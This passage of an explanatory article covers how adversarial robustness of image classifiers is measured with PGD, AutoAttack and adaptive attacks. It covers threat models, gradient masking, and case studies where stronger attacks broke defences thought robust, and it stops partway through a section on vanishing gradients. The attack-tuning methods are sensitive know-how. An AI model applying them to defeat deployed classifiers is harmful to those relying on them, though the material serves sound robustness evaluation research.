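# PGD, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks: how robust accuracy is measured

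## What does robust accuracy measure, and what can an attack show about it?

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly however an attacker changes them within a fixed small bound. Nearly all the work on it uses image classifiers, and researchers usually estimate it by attacking a model and counting the images it still labels correctly. The usual attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack. PGD changes an image step by step in the direction that raises the model's error. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed as a minimal test for any new defence.

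The measure goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that for every image tested, a change almost too small to see could make a network give the wrong label. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes rarely produce one, so finding one takes a search. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

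Random testing is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. An attacker who deliberately looks for the failure may find it in seconds. Attacks are the practical way to look for a model's worst behaviour, so they are useful even to people who expect no real attacker.

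### The threat model

A robustness figure needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

A digital image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ε is the bound on whichever norm the threat model uses.

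Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 means that all colour values may change at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps up or down, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses 8/255 as the standard setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes.

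Its ℓ2 setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 0.5, which limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image. The attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by about 2/255 of their range each.

These bounds are meant to be small enough that the correct label never changes. Much larger bounds make the question meaningless. At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Even very small bounds can be enough to fool an undefended network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step out of 255.

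Real attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ bound, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited. They argue that a model which fails under such a narrow bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. That seems right, but the argument applies only to models that fail. A high score under an ℓ∞ bound doesn't show how a model will handle a rotated image or a sticker on the object.

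A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, its code and any defence built into it. A score-based attacker sees only the score the model gives each class. The score-based attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries square-shaped changes at random positions and never computes a gradient. Robust accuracy normally refers to the white-box attacker because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a security mechanism should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

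An attacker can aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Robust accuracy counts every error, so the untargeted goal is the relevant one. Targeted attacks are still useful because trying each wrong class in turn sometimes succeeds where a single untargeted attempt fails.

### Robust accuracy as a formula

Suppose there are n test images x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to x. Then

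$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the perturbed image must still be a valid image. The minimum corresponds to the worst perturbation for each image, so a single successful δ makes that image contribute 0. Because δ = 0 is permitted, an image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

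Papers often also report an attack success rate, which has a different denominator. If a model labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 20 of those 80, the attack success rate is 25% (20 of 80) and the accuracy under attack is 60% (60 of 100).

The formula takes the worst case for each image, then averages across images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that this average hides the inputs that are easiest to attack. To expose some of them, they chose training images likely to lie near a decision boundary, relabelled each with the most plausible wrong class, and trained a network by a method meant to make it resistant to attack. They then searched within ε = 8/255 for changes that would restore the original label. They found them for 91.10% of the relabelled images that the network had learned,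 while the conventional attack success rate on ordinary images was 36.82%. This is perhaps not very surprising, since the original labels were correct. The result does not make the conventional figure wrong, but it shows that some groups of images can be far more vulnerable than the average.

### The losses that attacks climb

The formula depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Most tiny changes to the input leave the answer unchanged, so right-or-wrong results can't guide a search toward an error. Attacks instead try to raise a loss, a smoothly varying number that tends to be high when the model is wrong.

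Both of the basic losses start from the logits, the raw class scores z₁ … z_K that a network with K classes produces. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y:

$$\text{CE}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}$$

The margin loss skips the probabilities and compares the highest wrong-class logit with the true one:

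$$\text{margin}=\max_{j\neq y} z_j-z_y$$

The margin loss is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. For example, suppose a four-class classifier gives the true class a logit of 2.0 and the other three classes 1.9 each. The model is right, with a cross-entropy of 1.31 and a margin loss of −0.1. On a second image, it gives the true class 2.0, one wrong class 2.1 and the other two −5. The model is now wrong and its margin loss is +0.1, but its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.75.

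The choice of loss function affects how well an attack works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions in attacks that look for the smallest successful change to an input, and attacks using the worst loss needed changes three times as large as those using the best. The best was a margin loss on the logits, and the worst was cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended. Cross-entropy is still the typical starting point.

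### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the change to the image is within ε and that the model mislabels the altered image. If an attack fails, either no allowed change fools the model on that image or the attack missed one that does, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that were there all along.

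An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. The images it breaks are certainly not robust, but some of the others may not be either. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. An attack's estimate is always biased in the model's favour. More test images reduce the random error in both kinds of estimate, but only a better attack reduces this bias. The bias can be large. A stronger attack lowered the measured accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each image before classifying it, from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10.

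A proof works from the other side. If someone proves that no allowed change alters the correct prediction on an image, that image certainly counts towards robust accuracy, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. An image without a proof may still be robust, because the proof method may simply be too weak. This gives

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

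Occasionally the two bounds meet. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translates a network into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, then uses a solver to search for an allowed image that the network misclassifies. Given enough time, the solver either finds such an image or proves that there is none. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. For large networks, the solver runs out of time. Computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

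Certifying a model means proving something about it. PGD and AutoAttack certify nothing, although people often describe their results as if they did. "Robust accuracy" commonly refers to both a model's true worst-case accuracy and its measured accuracy under a particular attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) is typical in defining it as the percentage of test samples classified correctly under attack and treating AutoAttack as a reliable estimate of the worst case. That may be reasonable for many models, but it assumes that the attack is strong enough.

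As Jung and Szyller note, one counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate. Refuting a reported robust accuracy of 60% requires an attack that breaks more than 40% of the images, because the figure already counts 40% as failures.

### Five images and two attacks

Since every success is conclusive, evaluators can pool the successes of different attacks. Suppose a model labels five clean test images correctly, and two attacks with the same ε give these results:

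| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | survives | survives | survives |
| 2 | broken | survives | broken |
| 3 | survives | broken | broken |
| 4 | broken | broken | broken |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Robust accuracy on the five images is at most 40%, because three of them have known adversarial examples. The lower of the two averages is 60%, which is too high because only attack A breaks image 2 and only attack B breaks image 3. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case for each input rather than the average for any single attack, and AutoAttack combines its four attacks in the same way. If image 1 is proven robust but image 5 is not, the true value is either 20% or 40%, and more runs of the same two attacks may never show which.

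Pooling attacks helps only if they fail on different images, so adding a second attack nearly identical to the first does little but increase computing time.

### Adversarial training, gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The best-known way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated afresh as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

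$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, and 𝔼 for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a low value of the whole expression would guarantee robustness, but PGD solves it only approximately, so the guarantee is lost. The method has still held up well. Among the five defences that Uesato and colleagues attacked, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy stayed just under its original 47%, while the other four fell below 10%.

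Some defences raise measured robust accuracy without removing adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for methods that leave a model without useful gradients. For example, a model might round every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying. A tiny change to the image then usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in, even though images that fool the model still exist.

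The same paper found this masking in a weak form of adversarial training. A one-step gradient attack aimed directly at the trained network succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while attack images built on a separate substitute network and then shown to the defended one succeeded 38.54% of the time. Masking can be deliberate, but it is often accidental, and the people who built the defence may believe the robust accuracy they report.

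PGD with its usual settings and AutoAttack are standard attacks, which run in much the same way on any model. An evaluator designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Against the rounding model, for instance, the evaluator can compute gradients as if there were no rounding, then check the resulting images on the real model. The white-box threat model already grants the attacker this knowledge, so an adaptive attack keeps the same ε and the same rules.

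Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observe that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. Carlini and colleagues therefore judged tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". Adaptive evaluation has become more common, at least nominally. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences evaluated with some adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

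## How does PGD work, and why did it become the default attack?

PGD grew out of a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it on the theory that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, the slope of the loss at the original image is a good guide to the worst image nearby. The attack is

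$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear, no ℓ∞ attack could do better, because the bound limits each value separately. The loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large increase.

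FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a logistic model that classifies handwritten 3s and 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so FGSM can miss many perturbations that would fool them. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and measured 32.7% accuracy under FGSM but 3.5% under PGD with 20 steps. A network they trained on FGSM images was more accurate under FGSM (95.1%) than on clean images (90.3%), but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The network had overfitted to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

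### The PGD update

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, usually well below ε, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each colour value to within ε of its original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues preferred the sign step for this norm because it makes the step size easier to choose. Under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

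Repeated FGSM was already known as the "basic iterative method", which starts from the original image. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the allowed region instead. Different starting points can lead to different final images, so the attacker can run PGD several times on each image and keep any result that fools the model.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the model has two classes. The true-class logit exceeds the wrong-class logit by

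$$m=2x_1-x_2-0.47$$

Here m is the margin loss with its sign reversed, so the model classifies the image correctly when m is positive. The image is (0.50, 0.50), ε is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. The attack starts from the image to keep the arithmetic simple. The loss rises as m falls, so each step lowers x₁ by 0.01 and raises x₂ by 0.01, which reduces m by 0.03.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
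| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| 4, before projection | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| 4, after projection | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.06 |

The first step produces a tie, and the second produces an error. The fourth step would take both pixels 0.04 away from their original values, so the projection returns them to where they were after step 3. FGSM would have reached that point in one step because m is linear. PGD would also have reached it from a random start at (0.51, 0.48), after five steps. In a real network, the signs of the gradient change along the way, so the route and the starting point affect the result.

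### The choices left to the user

PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. The name doesn't specify the step size, number of random starts or loss, although the loss is cross-entropy unless a paper says otherwise. The steps have to be long enough in total to use the budget, and a colour value that starts at one end of its allowed range has to move 2ε to reach the other.

Papers that report PGD-20 results can use different step sizes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang et al., 2026) tests CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 with steps of 0.8/255, so 20 steps cover exactly 2ε. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) also reports PGD-20 but uses steps of 2/255 at the same ε, enough to cover 5ε.

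PGD's settings can change the measured accuracy by several points, even on a well-behaved model. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3 with steps of 0.01. Its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 20 starts, the figures fell to 90.4% and 89.3%. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, so the lowest is the best estimate.

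### The argument that PGD stands for all gradient attacks

PGD increases the loss from its starting point until it reaches a local maximum, where no small change to the input raises the loss further. A neural network's loss has many local maxima, and in principle the highest could be far above those PGD finds. Earlier researchers had mostly considered the search for the worst perturbation intractable, so they used one-step approximations such as FGSM.

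Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters. They ran PGD 20 times on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, each time from a uniformly random point in the allowed region, and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose similarly each time and soon levelled off. They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

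The runs appear to have reached many separate maxima with nearly equal loss. Their final points were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped between maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.

If all the local maxima within reach have similar loss values, the choice of gradient method should hardly matter. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would find significantly better maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD would then resist every first-order attack, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared this with cryptography, which commonly guarantees security only against attackers with limited computing power. They considered the restriction to first-order attacks reasonable because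 nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients.

They also acknowledged that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, and only suggest that gradient methods would struggle to find them. The conjecture does not cover attackers who search by other methods.

The agreement among a hundred thousand PGD runs shows that PGD is consistent, but it is weaker evidence about other methods. Ten images are also a small sample, and runs with similar losses can have different outcomes when an image is close to being misclassified. The same MNIST network lost 2.8 points of accuracy when the number of starts rose from one to 20. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to Carlini and Wagner's margin loss made the attack slightly weaker on both datasets.

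*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD ends near a local maximum of a squared-error loss if the steps and ε are small enough and the network is wide enough. The theorem does not establish how high that maximum is relative to other local maxima.

### Does the argument hold for other models?

On small networks, exact solvers can find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Tjeng and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST classifiers. For an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, PGD gave an accuracy of 90.97%, close to the exact robust accuracy of 90.26%. They also tested networks trained without PGD images to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss. PGD overstated the robust accuracy of one of these by only 0.27 points at ε = 0.1, but the error grew with ε. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD gave 60.78%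 and the exact figure was 51.02%. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was only slightly less than ε from the image.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also examined models trained to be provably robust. Correcting for problems such as a loss of zero, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow, lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points. On one CIFAR-10 model, the corrected accuracy was within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound. Uncorrected PGD therefore overestimates the robustness of models like these, but only slightly.

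In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, a related gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change. On two very small MNIST networks, they used a solver to find the true minimum for ten images and nine target labels each. Where the solver finished, the minimum ℓ∞ change was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack had found. They took this as support for the universality hypothesis. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because the gradient at first led away from it. Taking a small step in the right direction before the search helped, but random steps did not help much. This suggests that many random starts can all miss the same adversarial example.

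PGD fails most clearly on models whose training distorts the loss. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested two defences that require little computation, on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired images. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

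| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts for individual images on the clean-logit-pairing model. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.3 guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below one tenth. For some images, the loss passed that level only from a good starting point. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had found tightly clustered final losses.

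So the inference holds fairly well for adversarially trained networks at modest ε, including the networks it was first drawn from, but it can fail badly elsewhere. PGD did eventually break the two logit defences, but only with larger steps and far more starts than anyone uses by default. An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the inference will hold for a new defence.

### Why PGD spread

PGD takes little compute and is easy to write. Each step needs one gradient, which the usual software computes automatically, and users can choose how many steps to run. Ye and colleagues measured 44 seconds for one pass of adversarial training over CIFAR-10 on one H100 graphics processor, including ten PGD steps for every image. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they cut the attack to two steps for training and used ten for testing.

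Researchers who did adversarial training already had PGD in their code. PGD also has some theoretical support as the inner loop of training. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, if an attack finds the perturbation with the highest loss, an ordinary training step on that perturbed image also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold, because networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only local maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

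A network trained and tested with the same attack may resist only that attack, as the FGSM-trained network did. PGD-trained networks did much better. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, and its accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against 20. They published their code and invited others to attack the models.

PGD's reputation probably owes most to the survival of models trained against it. When new attacks broke seven defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, this form of adversarial training was among the few that withstood them. Carlini, Katz and colleagues also proved a benefit on their small network. For the 35 combinations of image and target label where the solver finished on the network both with and without adversarial training, the training raised the average size of the smallest successful change from 0.039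 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can undo that result, but it covers only a few images on that one network. The defence's success is also only indirect evidence that PGD is a good test, since an attack can be good enough to train against and still miss errors in other models.

### PGD beside AutoAttack in 2026

Papers that run AutoAttack still report PGD as well. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* describes PGD as a universal first-order adversary and reports PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50 next to AutoAttack. Its own CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 61.87%, 61.42% and 61.11% under the three PGD attacks, and 54.56% under AutoAttack. Going from 10 to 50 PGD steps lowers the result by only 0.76 points, so two of the three PGD columns could be dropped.

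PGD is fast enough to run repeatedly during training, while AutoAttack is too slow. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) runs PGD-10 after every pass over the training data to choose which version of the network to keep, then runs AutoAttack for the final figure. Ye and colleagues also keep the version with the highest PGD accuracy, but they choose it on the test set, which makes their reported figures somewhat optimistic, particularly for PGD.

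Their CIFAR-10 results show how much robust accuracy can differ between PGD and AutoAttack. ExGrad, their training method, mixes gradients from clean and attacked images, and one setting limits how far the mixture can move from equal weights. AWP is an earlier method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The two middle columns show results for two attacks within AutoAttack. The first is its self-tuning version of PGD with cross-entropy, and the second uses a different loss to target particular wrong classes.

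| Training method | PGD-20 | Self-tuning PGD, cross-entropy | Self-tuning PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 53.41% | 52.69% | 49.15% | 49.12% |
| AWP | 56.48% | 55.80% | 51.09% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, loosest setting | 59.23% | 57.48% | 49.98% | 49.96% |

ExGrad's robust accuracy is 2.75 points higher than AWP's under PGD-20 but 1.11 points lower under AutoAttack. With a tighter setting, ExGrad slightly beats AWP under both. Most of the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results comes from the targeted attack, so better step sizes alone would not have closed it.

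Gonçalves and colleagues added a module to a network that rescales its internal signals. The module raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, from 44.28% to 47.28%. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the modified network's accuracy by less than two points. The module does seem to help, but the gain measured with PGD-20 is about three times the gain measured with AutoAttack.

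In other papers, the attacks give the same ranking. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports results for PGD, a margin-loss attack and AutoAttack, and its method scores highest among the compared models under all three. The PGD results there mainly allow comparison with older papers. They can't lower AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy much, because AutoAttack already contains a stronger form of PGD with the same loss.

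The individual steps of a PGD attack also provide information that a final accuracy figure omits. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tracked 20-step attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained models with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these models better. This measure may be useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't account for adversarial examples that PGD fails to find.

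Some papers still rely on PGD alone for a main result. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists PGD-50 as the only attack in its CIFAR-100 comparison, where accuracy rises from 14.21% with standard adversarial training to 18.74% with its method. That gain may well be real, but it could be smaller under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues measured a 9.5-point gain with PGD-20, and two thirds of it disappeared when they used AutoAttack.

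## When does PGD report more robustness than a model has, and what gives it away?

PGD overestimates robustness when it misses adversarial examples within ε. This happens for two main reasons. The search may stop before it reaches them because the steps are too small or too few, or because the loss surface is bumpy. The loss may also have no usable gradient, so the search hardly moves. Evaluators can check for both problems, but none of the checks is conclusive.

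### An ensemble that fell from 48% to 0%

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence by Pang and colleagues that combines several small networks into one classifier. Its training rewards the networks for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that a change that fools one won't fool the rest. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

Nothing in the training seemed likely to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected an ordinary attack to work if run properly. The original evaluation used ten steps of ε/10, which can move a colour value by only ε in total, although it may need to move by 2ε. Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack one change at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

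| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The larger step size alone accounts for 22 of the 48 points. Increasing the number of steps beyond 250 made no further difference, so an evaluator who stopped there would have had good reason to think the attack had converged. The model's accuracy was still 10% at that point, and it later fell to zero.

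The attack that finally succeeded, by Brendel and colleagues, works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies (here one that PGD had made with ε = 0.15) and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. It can therefore find adversarial examples that PGD misses as it searches outwards from the original.

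The published results already looked odd. At ε = 0.02 the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network, and the paper's main text did not discuss this. The basic iterative method also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in their starting points. The paper's long list of attacks added little assurance, because three of them were the basic iterative method, PGD and PGD with momentum, which usually fail together.

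### Logit pairing and bumpy losses

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. The paper claimed the best accuracy yet against white-box attacks. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, it reported 27.9% accuracy against attacks aimed at a random wrong class, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

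The developers of adversarial logit pairing released evaluation code that ran PGD for 20 steps by default. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) found that accuracy dropped significantly at 100 steps. Its own targeted PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

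They also plotted the loss around individual test images. Compared with an ordinary network, the defended one sometimes had a bumpier surface with lower loss close to the image. PGD needed more steps to climb this surface, but with enough steps it reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy at ε = 16/255. The defence's developers accepted the result for the released models but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models, which weakens the comparison with the original claim.

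Mosbach and colleagues attacked a different released model, fine-tuned for a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten steps of 2/255 and 10.0% under 400 steps of 4/255. With 100 random starts, it was 3.6%.

Logit pairing may still add some robustness. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them at ε = 16/255. Under the strongest attack, the best network with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy, against 7.3% for the best with adversarial training alone. They could not tell whether the 3.4-point difference was robustness or another effect of the distorted loss. They recommend trying many combinations of step size and step count, as well as many starts, before believing a PGD result.

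No single step size suits every model. When Croce and Hein compared three fixed step sizes on 43 models, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest accuracy. But on some models with masked gradients, 2ε worked best, which can move a colour value across its whole allowed range in one step. Steps that long probably help because they jump over bumps in the loss where smaller steps get stuck.

### Going in circles

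PGD can also stop making progress long before it runs out of steps. Each step depends only on the current point, so if a run with a fixed step size returns exactly to an earlier point, it repeats the same moves for the rest of the run. This often happens at the edge of the allowed region. A step leaves the region, the projection brings it back, the next gradient points the other way, and the attack bounces between two points.

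*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) saves computing time by stopping each PGD run once it repeats a point. The paper tested this on twelve robust models, with runs of up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Stopping early removed about 90% of the steps or more on eight of the models, and the measured accuracy stayed exactly the same. When PGD fooled a model, it typically took only two or three steps.

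An accuracy that stays flat between step 100 and step 1,000 may therefore mean only that most of the runs are cycling through the same points. A smaller step or a new starting point might still succeed. For adversarially trained models, cycling seems to inflate measured robustness only slightly. Doldo and colleagues used the saved steps for new random starts, and accuracy on seven CIFAR models changed by at most about a third of a point. The effect can be much larger on a model with a bumpier loss surface. When Mosbach and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, using 10,000 starts instead of one removed most of its remaining accuracy.

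### When the gradient vanishes

More steps and more starts don't help if there is no gradient to follow. Cross-entropy can cause this by itself when a model is very confident. Differentiating the loss with respect to the logits gives pᵢ for each wrong class i and p_y − 1 for the true class y, where p is the probability the model assigns. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

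$$\nabla_x\text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The attack lowers the true-class logit and raises the others, weighting each wrong class by its probability. These weights add up to 1 − p_y, so they all shrink towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

Suppose a model gives an image the logits (10, 8, 2, 1), and the first class is correct. Softmax gives that class a probability of about 0.88 and the second class about 0.12, so the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant preserves their order, so the model's decisions and its true robust accuracy stay the same.

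Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds positive numbers below roughly 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The table shows the four weights in the gradient after rounding.

| Logits multiplied by | True class | Second class | Third class | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.120 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

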